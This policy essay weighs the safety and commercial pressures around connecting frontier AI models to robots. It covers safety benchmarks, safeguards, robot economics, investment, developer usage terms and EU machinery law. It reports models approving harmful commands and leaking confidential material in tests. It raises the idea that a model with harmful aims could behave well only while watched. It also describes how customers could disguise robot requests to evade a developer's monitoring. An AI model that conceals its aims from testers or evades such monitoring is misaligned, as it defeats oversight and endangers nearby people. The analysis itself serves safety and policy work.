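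A model failed this test if it approved at least one seriously harmful command. That is a reasonable standard for a machine that lives with someone, but it doesn't show how often a model would go wrong. The paper first appeared in 2024, so the models are several generations old. They also only had to approve actions in text, and a robot of that time would probably have struggled to take the cane. The researchers' conclusion was fairly moderate. According to Lindahl (2025), they warned that language models should not be the *only* systems controlling robots in places such as care homes and factories, and they called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

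Sharrock and colleagues found less obvious failures in a side test that put the models under pressure. Claude Opus 4.1 used the robot vacuum cleaner to photograph a laptop screen showing confidential material and sent the picture. The image was blurry, and the researchers thought the model might not have realised what it showed. OpenAI's GPT-5 declined to send a picture but disclosed where the laptop was, which could also have helped someone seeking the material.

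Google DeepMind has built several tests of physical safety under the name ASIMOV. The second version, which Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues describe in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tests whether models recognise common dangers, such as handing a hot cup of coffee to a child. It also tests whether they stay within the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much it can lift, and whether they notice danger developing in a video. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, reports that the leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all broke such limits at least 30 per cent of the time when they had to combine the limits with physics and images.

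Scores have risen quickly since then. Utomo lists Google DeepMind's results for two newer safety tests:

| Test | ER 1.6 (April 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | ER 2 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following safety instructions | 47.2% | 91.4% | 95.9% | 97.9% |
| Detecting a person within one metre | 51.1% | 83.4% | 77.1% | 93.0% |

The general-purpose models did better on both tests than ER 1.6, a model that Google DeepMind had trained specifically for robots. Developers could build on ER 1.6 for months even though it followed safety instructions less than half the time. The jump in score from ER 1.6 to ER 2 could reflect better judgement, or training on situations that closely resemble the test. Outside researchers would need to write new tests to find out which, because the same company made the model and chose the existing tests.

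The July release also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a planner that directs a VLA. According to Parada, it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls, can predict that a task is impossible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. These are the right abilities to test in a planner. Success rates tend to count asking for help as a failure, because a robot that stops to ask hasn't finished the job. The launch post gave no scores, which Utomo notes are in a separate Google DeepMind technical report. *ARC* points out that ASIMOV-Agentic evaluates a model under test conditions and doesn't certify a whole robot or settle what that robot may do at a particular site.

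Determined users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards against harmful instructions. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source test of how well models resist such attempts (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026). Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of them and ER 2 82 per cent. 凤凰网 stresses that the higher score is Argon's, not that of Gemini Robotics 2.5, which came out on the same day. The test has only hundreds of prompts, so 99.5 per cent could mean that one or two got through, and an attacker who can keep trying may make many more attempts than the test does.

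### Safeguards in place of withholding

Robot companies that connect frontier models to their machines usually argue that safeguards make it unnecessary to keep the models off actuators, not that the models are perfectly safe. The main safeguards are refusal by the model, an automatic stop when people come near, and limits on force and speed.

Refusal depends on the model detecting the danger, which is harder on a robot than in a chat window because the same request can be safe or dangerous depending on what is in the room. George Pappas, the senior author of a *Science Robotics* paper on the subject, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is safe when it goes into a mug but not when it goes onto someone's hand (GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026)). The paper recommends explicit written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the system,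 and training data that includes safety information.

A stop near people is simpler and more dependable, provided it is independent of the model. A factory might use a laser scanner with its own electronics that halts the robot whenever someone enters a marked zone, whatever the model is doing. ER 2's ability to stop a humanoid is not independent, because the same model plans the work and detects people. In the test above, it was wrong about people within a metre in 7 per cent of cases. It may also be too slow. Utomo found that developers who stream images to ER 2 through Google's public service can send only one frame a second. A person walking at a normal pace covers about 1.4 metres in that time.

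Google DeepMind doesn't present this feature as a replacement for a scanner. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, the company described stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its terms for ER 2 forbid using the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Taken literally, that ban could exclude a humanoid carrying heavy parts past factory workers.

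Limits on force and speed are good at preventing crushed fingers, but they do nothing about harm that takes little force.

The table applies the three safeguards to cases from the tests.

| Case | Refusal by the model | Independent stop near people | Force and speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes away a person's cane | Prevents it if the model sees the harm | Prevents it, unless the robot's job is to assist people | Little effect, because a cane is light |
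| Robot photographs a confidential screen | Prevents it if the model recognises the material | No effect | No effect |
| Robot dog walks towards a table of people | No effect, because the command looks harmless | Prevents it | Reduce the impact |
| Robot pours hot water on a hand | Prevents it if the model notices the hand | Prevents it, unless the robot serves drinks | No effect on the burn |

Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, so one safeguard can catch some of what another misses. If one missed 2 per cent of dangerous situations and another missed 7 per cent, and their misses were unrelated, only about one situation in 700 would get past both. But two checks that run in the same model are likely to fail together. If glare on the camera hides a person from ER 2, the model will probably neither refuse the instruction nor stop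 the robot. An independent scanner doesn't use that camera, so adding one would help much more than adding another check by the same model.

Household and care robots are the hardest case because they have to touch people and work beside them. An owner who wants help getting out of a chair has to switch off or relax the stop. Refusal is then the main protection against most of the harms in the table.

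All three safeguards could also miss a harmful plan made up of harmless steps. A warehouse robot could block a fire exit with boxes while lifting nothing heavy, moving slowly and keeping away from people, and an instruction to put boxes by the east wall gives the model no reason to refuse. People who worry about an AI's aims are mainly concerned with this kind of plan. Withholding has its clearest advantage over the alternatives against such plans, because it stops the model from moving the boxes whether or not anyone understands the model's aims.

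### What better scores would change

Low success rates protect people to some extent. A robot that often fails won't get much unsupervised work and would be bad at carrying out a harmful plan. If such a plan needs ten physical steps and the robot completes each one 60 per cent of the time, it has about a 0.6 per cent chance of completing all ten. At 96 per cent per step the chance is 66 per cent, and at 99.8 per cent it is 98 per cent.

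But this protection is weaker than the first figure implies. If the robot can try each step up to three times, even the 60 per cent robot completes the plan about half the time. Retrying only works where nobody notices two failed attempts and a failed attempt doesn't ruin the next one. An empty warehouse at night might meet these conditions, but a busy kitchen would not. Nobody chose this protection as a safety measure, and every robot company is working to remove it.

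People who mainly fear accidents can reasonably treat better scores as good news. A robot that reaches for the right object, finishes the job and notices people nearby will hurt fewer of them, and long records from real workplaces would be strong evidence of that. Such records would also suit site-and-task limits, because tests are most informative about the places and tasks they covered. If Apollo 2 sorted brackets at the Hungarian plant for a year without hurting anyone, a regulator could let it continue that work there, but the record would be much weaker evidence that it was safe in a hospital.

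A success rate measures whether the robot did what the testers asked, so it can't rule out that the model has harmful aims. A model with such aims could have good reasons to sort brackets correctly while people were checking. Tests of refusal are more relevant to the model's aims, but a model can refuse every harmful request from other people and still have harmful aims of its own. It might also behave differently once it can tell that it is no longer being tested.

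Better scores make that worry more pressing. The skill that lets a robot close a toolbox 93 per cent of the time can be used for any purpose, and no one yet has a comparable test of what the model would do with it.

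## Weighing the commercial and state pressure to connect models to robots

A company that keeps a model off its robots gives up whatever the model would have earned. Five pressures can make that expensive: the wages a robot saves, investors' hopes, the data that working robots collect, competition between model developers, and government support. Some are weaker than the publicity about humanoids suggests, and they don't all favour the same kind of model.

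### What an hour of robot work costs

A robot may work two shifts a day but take twice as long as a person over each box. To compare the two, a buyer can calculate what the robot costs per *human-equivalent hour*, meaning the amount of work that a person does in an hour:

Cost per human-equivalent hour = [(price ÷ years of life + yearly upkeep) ÷ hours per year + supervision cost per hour] ÷ speed relative to a person

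Suppose a robot costs $60,000, lasts four years, needs $6,000 of upkeep a year and works 4,000 hours a year, about twice as many as a full-time employee. Price and upkeep come to $21,000 a year, or $5.25 an hour. If one worker looks after four or five robots, supervision adds about $6 an hour, for a total of $11.25. The cost of getting an hour's worth of human work done is then $22.50 if the robot works at half human speed, and $45 if it works at a quarter.

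Agility Robotics charges much more than that for its two-legged Digit. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives the prices from a filing for the company's stock-market listing. A customer can buy a Digit for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or subscribe to one for about $8,500 a month, plus $25,000 for deployment. Agility assumes a robot lasts five years. The table combines these prices with the 4,000 hours and $6 of supervision from the first example.

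| Robot | At full human speed | At half speed | At a quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary $60,000 robot | $11.25 | $22.50 | $45.00 |
| Digit, bought | $26.00 | $52.00 | $104.00 |
| Digit, by subscription | $32.75 | $65.50 | $131.00 |

Sacra's *RaaS Expands Warehouse Customer Base* estimates that a warehouse worker costs about $50,000 to $60,000 a year, or $25 to $30 an hour for 2,000 hours. To match that cost, a Digit that the customer owns would have to work at roughly 87 to 104 per cent of human speed, and one on subscription would have to work faster than a person. Sacra's estimate is rough, and most humanoids go to China, where wages are lower and a robot would have to work even faster to match the cost of a worker.

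Employing people has costs besides wages. Yao Maoqing, a senior vice-president at AgiBot, argues in China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) that robots also help with recruitment difficulties and high staff turnover. A factory that can't fill its night shift would compare the robot with an idle production line, so it might accept a slow machine at $50 an hour.

Other kinds of robot already easily save enough in wages to justify their price. HumanoidMegaHub reports that the Japanese retailer Aeon opened a logistics hub in October 2026 where more than 90 robots are three to four times as productive as human workers. The hub cut 39 jobs, in a year when Aeon's total workforce grew by more than 11,000. Specialised machines in a building designed for them can be that productive without looking like people, and many do it without a language model. Companies therefore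 have a strong wage incentive to automate, but less of one to buy humanoids today.

### What a better model is worth to the owner

A better model affects the last two variables in the formula, supervision and speed. Starting from a purchased Digit at half speed, which costs $52 per human-equivalent hour, these changes would have the following effects:

- Halving the purchase price brings the cost to $42.
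- Halving supervision brings it to $46.
- Doubling the speed brings it to $26.

Speed matters most because all the other costs are divided by it, while price and supervision each affect only their own share of the total. Much of a robot's slowness comes from hesitating, missing a grasp and trying again, and training can reduce all of these, though a model can't make a motor turn faster than its design allows.

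Failures also increase the cost of supervision. If a robot attempts 100 items an hour and a worker paid $27.50 an hour spends one minute on each failure, that labour costs $1.83 an hour at a 96 per cent success rate. At 60 per cent it costs $18.33, three times the allowance in the table.

Falling hardware prices make the model even more important. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that Unitree sold its first five humanoids in 2023 for nearly 600,000 yuan each. By the first nine months of 2025, the average price was 167,600 yuan, about $24,000, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). The average fell partly because of smaller robots, which couldn't do heavy warehouse work. But even if the $60,000 robot in the first example were free, upkeep and supervision would still cost $7.50 an hour. At a quarter of human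 speed, that is $30 per human-equivalent hour, as much as the worker costs.

The same arithmetic shows roughly what withholding a model would cost a robot's owner. Suppose a new model raises a robot's speed from 50 to 75 per cent of a person's. Over a 4,000-hour year, the robot would do the equivalent of 1,000 extra hours of human work, worth $27,500 at the middle of Sacra's range. The owner would lose about that much each year if a rule prohibited using the model. Agility plans to have 7,000 Digits at work by 2030, and the loss across a fleet of that size would be over $190 million a year.

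A factory with ten robots would lose $275,000 a year. A manager would notice that, but companies routinely pay such sums for fences, inspections and insurance. Whether a company can tolerate the loss depends mostly on whether its competitors have to bear it too.

### Investors' money

Companies had raised more than $18.7 billion by mid-2026 to build foundation models for robots, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute. About $7.9 billion went to companies that mainly develop models and $10.8 billion to makers of humanoids. The largest recipients in the institute's table include Skild AI, with up to $2 billion, and Figure, with $1.9 billion.

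The total is approximate. It includes $1.23 billion for World Labs, whose models of three-dimensional spaces have several uses besides robots. Nearly 60 per cent falls under "Others", which the institute itemises only in a separate paper. But the total counts only capital raised, not what Amazon, Google and Tesla spend from their own revenue, so actual investment is probably higher. The institute says that dedicated funding for the safety of these models "rounds to zero". It is seeking such funding itself, but even if its estimate were a hundred times too low, safety funding would still be far smaller than total investment.

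Companies have continued to raise money since then:

- In July, the London company Humanoid raised $152 million and claimed 34,000 pre-orders, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*.
- In August, Unitree raised 6.1 billion yuan, about $905 million, by listing its shares in Shanghai.
- In November, SoftBank led a $500 million investment in Agile Robots of Munich, which Nvidia joined. *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the company planned to build about 2,000 humanoids in 2026.
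- Also in November, Digua Robotics raised $400 million, according to HumanoidMegaHub.
- In early December, AgiBot reportedly raised several billion yuan at a valuation above 60 billion yuan ($9 billion), as described in TechNode's *AgiBot reportedly raises billions of yuan at valuation above $9 billion* (2026).

Agility is due to receive more than $620 million from its merger with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a shell company that had already raised money on the stock exchange. Le Fil Robotique's *Les actionnaires de Churchill Capital XI approuvent la SPAC* (2026) reports that Churchill's shareholders approved the deal on November 2. These deals add about $2.6 billion, including Agility's merger but excluding AgiBot.

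Investors who paid these prices need the companies to sell far more robots. Agility had $1.8 million of sales in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, so the merger values it at about 1,400 times its sales. Unitree is in a much stronger position. Its revenue rose from 393 million yuan in 2024 to 1.7 billion in 2025 and it made a profit, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). China Tech Bite's *Unitree Going Public* gives a valuation of 60.9 billion yuan at the offer price. The shares closed 460 per cent higher on their first day of trading, so investors valued even Unitree at about 340 billion yuan, or 200 times its 2025 revenue.

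No company can justify such a valuation by selling robots for stage shows and laboratories, so its managers have a strong reason to resist any rule that would keep capable models off their machines. CnTechPost reports that Unitree also planned to spend about 85 per cent of its proceeds on research into AI models and robot bodies.

This pressure could disappear faster than the others. If share prices collapse, companies that lose money will cut their fleets whether or not anyone restricts their models, and only those whose robots pay for themselves will survive.

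### The data loop

Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but nobody had a comparable store of robot movements. Companies therefore hope that their robots will produce the data as they work. The steps are:

1. A company places robots with customers, even if people have to help them often.
2. The robots record what their cameras saw, what their joints did and whether the task succeeded. When a remote operator takes over, the recording also contains an example of how to correct the mistake.
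3. Developers train the next model on these recordings.
4. The improved robots need less help, so more customers buy them, and the larger fleet records more.

The Physical AI Safety Institute calls this the "data flywheel" and describes investment in robotics as a bet that the flywheel will work. If it does, the first company with a large fleet gets a growing lead. A restriction that delayed one company by a year would then cost it more than a year's sales, because its rivals would have trained on that year's recordings.

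The loop also gives companies a reason to deploy robots that don't yet save money. A Digit at half speed costs about $24.50 more per human-equivalent hour than a worker who costs $27.50 an hour, or $12.25 more for each hour the robot runs. If the maker values an hour of recordings at more than that, it can cover the customer's loss and still benefit.

Tesla's plans show how much a company will pay for such data. Tesla has no working fleet of humanoids to learn from, so it intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). If each cost $60,000 to build, Tesla would spend $600 million to $1.2 billion on robots that have no customers.

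AgiBot has some evidence that experience helps. China Daily reports that AgiBot's first factory workstation took about four months to go live, while copies took one to two weeks. But some of the time saved would come from engineers having already solved the layout and wiring, and copying a workstation is easier than starting a new task. Zhan Kun, another AgiBot executive, expects China's wide range of industries to give Chinese companies an advantage in training data.

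A large fleet can also produce less useful training data than its size suggests. *Amazon ma już milion robotów* (Łysoń, 2026) describes Amazon's wish to use the experience of its million robots to train others. Most of those robots carry shelves and carts, so their data can teach a model a lot about moving through traffic but very little about handling objects with fingers. A robot that sorts the same brackets for a year mostly records the same few movements. Digits had logged 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites by September 2026, about what 16 robots would produce in a year at 4,000 hours each.

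Companies have other sources of data, too. AWS points out that robots in simulation can gain months of experience in hours without hurting anyone. Developers can also train on ordinary video of people, and Tesla's academy needs real robots but no customers. The race for data is therefore good evidence that companies will connect models to many robots, but weaker evidence that they must first put those robots in homes and shops.

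### What the large AI companies are doing

The big developers have different reasons for being in robotics, and a restriction would hurt some much more than others.

Tesla has probably staked the most on a single robot. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that Tesla's profit fell 43 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, while its research spending rose 69 per cent and its capital spending more than doubled. Much of this spending goes to other projects, but Optimus is central to the growth Tesla promises investors and has no separate revenue yet. Tesla has started early production on a line designed to make a million robots a year.

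Amazon is a buyer, developer and investor. It uses FAR-1 in its warehouses, rents computing to robot companies through AWS, and owns part of Agility, whose other backers include Nvidia, SoftBank and Foxconn, according to I-Connect007. Amazon could cope fairly easily with a restriction on general-purpose humanoids, because most of its robots would keep working.

Nvidia profits whichever robot company wins. It sells the chips that train and run robot models, gives away models such as GR00T to encourage demand for those chips, and invests in robot makers. It also sells a safety system, Halos for Robotics, and Quartz (2026) reports that Agility is the first company to put parts of it into a robot. Nvidia could gain business from a rule that required an independent safety system on every robot, but it would lose a market under a full ban.

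Google DeepMind sells its planner to robot companies, so any limit on frontier planners would directly hurt its sales. Meta has opened a research centre for physical AI in Fremont, California, across the road from Tesla's plant, according to HumanoidMegaHub.

OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team by 2021. It later invested in 1X and Figure, and in 2025 began hiring for a new robotics team. In China, the language-model developer DeepSeek bought 141 million yuan of Unitree's shares in the August offering. Based on China Tech Bite's figures, this is about 0.2 per cent of the company. The stake is too small to influence what Unitree builds, but it gives DeepSeek a small financial interest in robots.

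A developer that refuses robot customers may send them to a competitor. This is a serious problem for planners, which are easy to replace, but less serious for a developer whose main income comes from chatbots and coding tools. OpenAI or Anthropic would lose little revenue today by giving up robots, whereas Figure or Agility has no other business.

### Government support

China has an explicit policy of connecting large models to robots. In November 2023 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published guidance on humanoids that called for a robot "brain" based on large AI models. The ministry wanted mass production by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027. In October 2025, the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan listed embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body, among the industries that should become new sources of growth.

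The state also supplies money and customers. HumanoidMegaHub lists China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Fund in its index of investors, and IDC counts government data centres among the buyers of humanoids. Such purchases can sustain the data loop even if private customers hesitate, because the state is paying for robots that mainly produce recordings.

US policy has concentrated more on supply chains. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told officials to bring companies and agencies together to identify supply problems for American makers of robots and drones. In September 2025, the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, which can lead to tariffs. Unitree warned investors about US tariffs, according to CnTechPost, and China Daily puts overseas sales at almost 44 per cent of Unitree's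 main revenue.

Tariffs and subsidies only modestly change the buyer's calculation. A 25 per cent tariff on the hypothetical $60,000 robot would raise its cost at half speed from $22.50 to about $24.40 per human-equivalent hour, and a 25 per cent subsidy would lower it to about $20.60. Governments have more influence when they fund research, buy robots or decide that a rival must not get ahead.

State support is the hardest of these pressures to counter, because a government that sees robots as a strategic industry will hesitate to restrict its own companies unless other countries do the same. Military use would add to that hesitation. HumanoidMegaHub's headlines for early December include "Digit joins the Air Force" and one about a Chinese military humanoid. But armed forces want machines they can control, and a government could promote factory robots while barring frontier models from weapons.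 State support therefore counts heavily against a full ban but much less against a named-actuator ban.

### Why demand may be overstated

In October 2025 Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system of several robot arms that picked, stored and grouped items at one workstation instead of three. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) reported that the system could handle about 75 per cent of the types of item Amazon stores and that the company was testing it at a site in South Carolina. Amazon expected it to become a core technology for same-day delivery. On February 25, 2026, Amazon added a note to the announcement saying that it no longer used Blue Jay.

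Amazon is one of the world's largest operators of robots, and it dropped Blue Jay so quickly that a product launch isn't good evidence of lasting demand. The decision also shows that an owner will disconnect a robot for ordinary business reasons. However, Amazon said the underlying technology would continue, and it now runs FAR-1 on other robots. Greenawalt credits AI and simulation with getting Blue Jay from concept to production in just over a year, compared with three or more years for earlier systems. Faster development makes it less expensive to abandon a robot and quicker to build its replacement.

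Sales forecasts deserve similar caution. AgiBot told China Daily in July that it expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026. Counterpoint's figures imply it shipped about 14,300 in the first nine months, so it would need to ship more than 25,000 in the last three. Zhan said the main obstacle was finding enough uses that pay, not manufacturing capacity. Most humanoids still go to entertainment, research and data collection, where a buyer doesn't need the robot to be cheaper than a worker.

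Tesla has also become more cautious. Musk now expects to deliver Optimus to outside customers around the end of 2027 and says that its hands, durability and AI all need more work. He told investors not to expect large sales that year, according to 易. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) gives a similar date for large-scale production. Tesla also aims to build a robot that doesn't wear out after a month. In the formula, shortening the $60,000 robot's life from four years to one month raises its hourly hardware cost from $3.75 to $180.

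In March 2025 Zhu Xiaohu, a well-known Chinese venture capitalist at GSR Ventures, said his firm was withdrawing from humanoid companies because he saw few real customers. That November, a spokeswoman for China's economic planning agency said the country had more than 150 humanoid makers and warned of a bubble and a flood of near-identical products. Investors seem to have ignored both warnings, given what happened to Unitree's shares nine months later.

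If robotics is a bubble, a crash would probably leave trained models, cheap parts and experienced engineers, so it would delay the connection of models to robots by a few years rather than end it. When many internet companies collapsed in 2000, the survivors used the cables and customers that the failed companies left behind. A delay could help anyone trying to establish a restriction, because fewer companies would have a fleet to defend.

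### Frontier models or small ones

Most of the pressure is for models that move robots well, and so far those haven't been frontier models. Figure had a partnership with OpenAI and could have used its models. Instead, it ended the partnership in February 2025 and later that month introduced Helix, which uses a small open model that Figure controlled and could run on the robot.

Robot models are growing, however. *Startup Releases 50-Billion-Parameter Physical General Foundation Model For Instant Robot Intelligence* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a model about 17 times the size of π0, and FAR-1 is even larger. AWS argues that VLAs have reached a ceiling because they react to what they see without predicting what will happen next. It recommends *world action models*, which generate the next camera images along with the movements, and gives Nvidia's 14-billion-parameter DreamZero as an example.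 AWS sells computing, so it would benefit from larger models, but its reasoning is plausible.

A larger model isn't necessarily a frontier model. Le Monde Informatique reports that FAR-1 beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on some visual tasks in Amazon's own tests. If a specialised model is better at locating a package, a warehouse would lose very little from a ban on frontier models.

Frontier models have more to offer as planners, and their value there depends on how often the work changes. If a factory gave its robot a new task every six months, AgiBot's one to two weeks of preparation would take up 4 to 8 per cent of the robot's working time. If preparation took four months, as it did for AgiBot's first workstation, the robot would be idle two thirds of the time. A planner that could start the new task from a spoken instruction would be worth little if preparation otherwise took a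 week or two, but a great deal if it took four months.

A household robot may get a new task every few minutes, with no engineer there to prepare it. The pressure to use frontier planners will therefore be strongest in homes, although very few robots are in homes now. A factory that makes the same part all year could accept a ban on frontier models with little loss, provided its engineers could still use them to write code and label data.

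## Finding who can still refuse or limit the connection

Even in homes, where the pressure to use frontier planners will be strongest, several parties could still object: the model's developer, cloud providers, robot makers, safety certifiers, regulators, courts, insurers and buyers. Most of them can refuse a robot because it behaves dangerously, but few can refuse one because of the model it uses.

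### Model developers

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can choose its customers, set conditions and cut off anyone who breaks them. Google lets any professional developer in a supported country use its planner, ER 2, but Google DeepMind gives On-Device 2 only to "trusted testers", who have to sign up.

The robotics section of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) warns that the models may act unpredictably and states that customers operate their hardware "completely at your own risk". It also repeats the ban on safety-critical work, such as in healthcare and transport. A separate clause excludes clinical practice and any use that a medical-device regulator oversees.

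Google nevertheless allows commercial use of ER 2. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* normally limit preview products to testing, but they exempt ER 2 by name. The April 2026 version exempted no robotics model. A factory can therefore use ER 2 in production, and the factory is the first to judge whether the work is safety-critical.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has more detailed rules for robots. They took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The rules cover hardware that acts on the model's output without human approval and could hurt someone, for instance by moving through a shared space, crushing a person or releasing a hazardous chemical. The customer has to meet three conditions:

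- A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time.
- The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if that person intervenes or the connection to Anthropic fails.
- The equipment, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce any limits on speed, force, reach and the like.

These conditions resemble site-and-task limits without a list of sites. They don't specify how many robots one person may watch. At $27.50 an hour, a separate watcher for each robot would cost $110,000 over a 4,000-hour year, while one watcher for five robots would cost $22,000 per robot. Customers will prefer to interpret the conditions as allowing one person to watch several robots.

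Anthropic exempts household devices that can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience. That probably covers a robot vacuum cleaner but not a humanoid that could fall on a child. It also exempts code and plans that a qualified person reviews before a machine executes them, so a model may write a robot's controller with that review.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including medicine and "product safety components". The policies don't mention robots. This rule could cover a robot that lifts patients, but a company could reasonably conclude that it doesn't cover one that carries laundry.

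OpenAI used to have a stronger way to refuse customers. Until October 2022, developers had to wait for its approval after submitting an app for review, and until that November they had to register their apps. Now a company that builds a model into its own product generally needs no prior approval. A model provider could bring back the requirement for robots alone, since it would have far fewer customers to review.

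All three developers also restrict the use of their models' outputs to train other models. Google forbids customers to develop competing models, and OpenAI forbids them to train substitutes for its own. Anthropic requires authorisation before anyone trains an AI model on its outputs. Taken literally, Anthropic's rule covers a company that uses Claude to label recordings for a robot policy, a use that four of the five rules described earlier would allow. The rule would be hard to enforce because the labels look like ordinary descriptions of images.

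The best-known Chinese developers have given up much of this control by publishing their models' weights. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0. Both are standard software licences with no terms about robots. The companies may set stricter terms for the models they host, but those terms don't bind someone who downloads the weights.

A customer that wants to evade the rules of a developer that hosts its model has to hide what it is doing. Robot traffic is fairly easy to recognise because it contains camera images and functions with names like "grasp". But the customer could rename the functions and have a small model describe the room in words, so that the requests looked like moves in a computer game. If the developer noticed, it could end the customer's access, and the customer would have to find another planner.

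### Models that run without their developer

Once someone downloads a model's weights, its developer can no longer see the requests sent to that copy, change it or cut off access. Licence conditions still apply, but the developer has to discover a violation before it can sue, and a court order doesn't delete copies in other countries. Because the best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, a refusal by every developer of closed models would delay a determined firm but not stop it.

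A developer keeps partial control over an on-device model that isn't public. Google can choose who receives On-Device 2 and put conditions in the contract. The model card also warns that Google evaluated the model mainly on standing robots with two arms, and that the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control are outside its scope. But once a tester has a working copy, Google may not be able to tell whether they have put it on a humanoid.

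Developers could keep some control by making the model check for permission once a week. A robot would then keep working during a short network failure, but a developer that withdrew permission might wait up to a week for the robot to stop. The check would have to be difficult to remove. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a fleet may otherwise require visits to warehouses, hospitals and private homes, but that a permanent connection creates security and privacy risks.

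### Cloud providers and robot makers

A cloud provider can refuse to run a model even if the developer allows its use on robots. AWS's responsible AI policy (2025) requires human oversight and testing when customers use AI for decisions that affect health or safety. The policy covers other companies' models as well as Amazon's, but it doesn't mention robots. AWS can ask customers how they intend to use a model, and could use the answers to find robot projects.

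It doesn't appear to use that power to keep models off robots, and it publishes instructions for adapting π0. AWS says SageMaker AI, its service for training and running models, isn't intended for hazardous environments or critical systems that could cause serious injury. The same clause doesn't forbid such uses, but it makes the customer liable for them.

Automated monitoring wouldn't detect much either. For customised versions of Amazon's Nova models, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes classifiers that look for harmful content, with no human review. The command "Move forward 10 centimetres" is not harmful content, even when something in front of the robot makes the movement dangerous. If a cloud provider did refuse a firm, the firm could buy its own computer and run a model on that.

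Robot makers control the connection to the motors. Unitree, for example, sells its G1 humanoid in a basic version and in more expensive versions that customers can program. Locking a robot to approved planners is harder. In September 2025, security researchers published a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree robots that gave an attacker full control. An owner could use such a flaw to remove a lock, or could buy from a maker that doesn't lock its robots.

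Makers also have safety staff who can object, though the company may overrule them. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denied this and said it had fired him for poor performance.

### European machinery law

Robots sold in the European Union will have to meet the new Machinery Regulation from January 20, 2027, with no transition period, according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026). For most machines, the manufacturer assesses its own product, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, but an outside body has to assess certain systems that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function.

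Under that threshold, if a humanoid uses ER 2 to decide when to stop for people, the model performs a safety function and the manufacturer may need an outside assessor. If a laser scanner stops the robot instead, the manufacturer can often assess the machine itself, although the same model still plans the robot's whole day. This encourages companies to use an independent scanner, which helps prevent accidents, but it also means that nobody outside the company has to examine the model.

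Another provision comes closer to restricting what the planner may do. The control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Like site-and-task limits, this suits a factory robot better than a household one. A household robot's manufacturer might define its task as "household assistance" and its space as the whole home. The manufacturer might also argue that a model whose weights are fixed after training isn't self-evolving.

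Under the regulation, an owner who changes the model can also take on the manufacturer's legal duties. This happens when someone modifies a machine in a way its manufacturer didn't plan, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Digital changes count, so replacing a small planner with a frontier model could qualify. It probably wouldn't if the manufacturer allowed for other planners from the start.

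The EU's AI Act adds duties specific to AI, such as data governance and human oversight, but in 2026 lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, they will now apply from December 2, 2027, for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2028 for the rest, which is mainly AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

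Lawmakers also removed machinery from the direct scope of those duties. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), by two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, explains that the European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and that until then manufacturers have no binding AI-specific rules for safety functions. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, leaving no record showing whether the sensors or the model caused the failure.

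The gap is real, although the unions have an interest in stricter rules. Manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but, as Ståhl and Romani say, a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't contain. Few members of the European Parliament opposed the changes, which passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). Even the original duties would have regulated how companies build and supervise an AI system, without banning frontier models from robots.

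### Standards and other countries' laws

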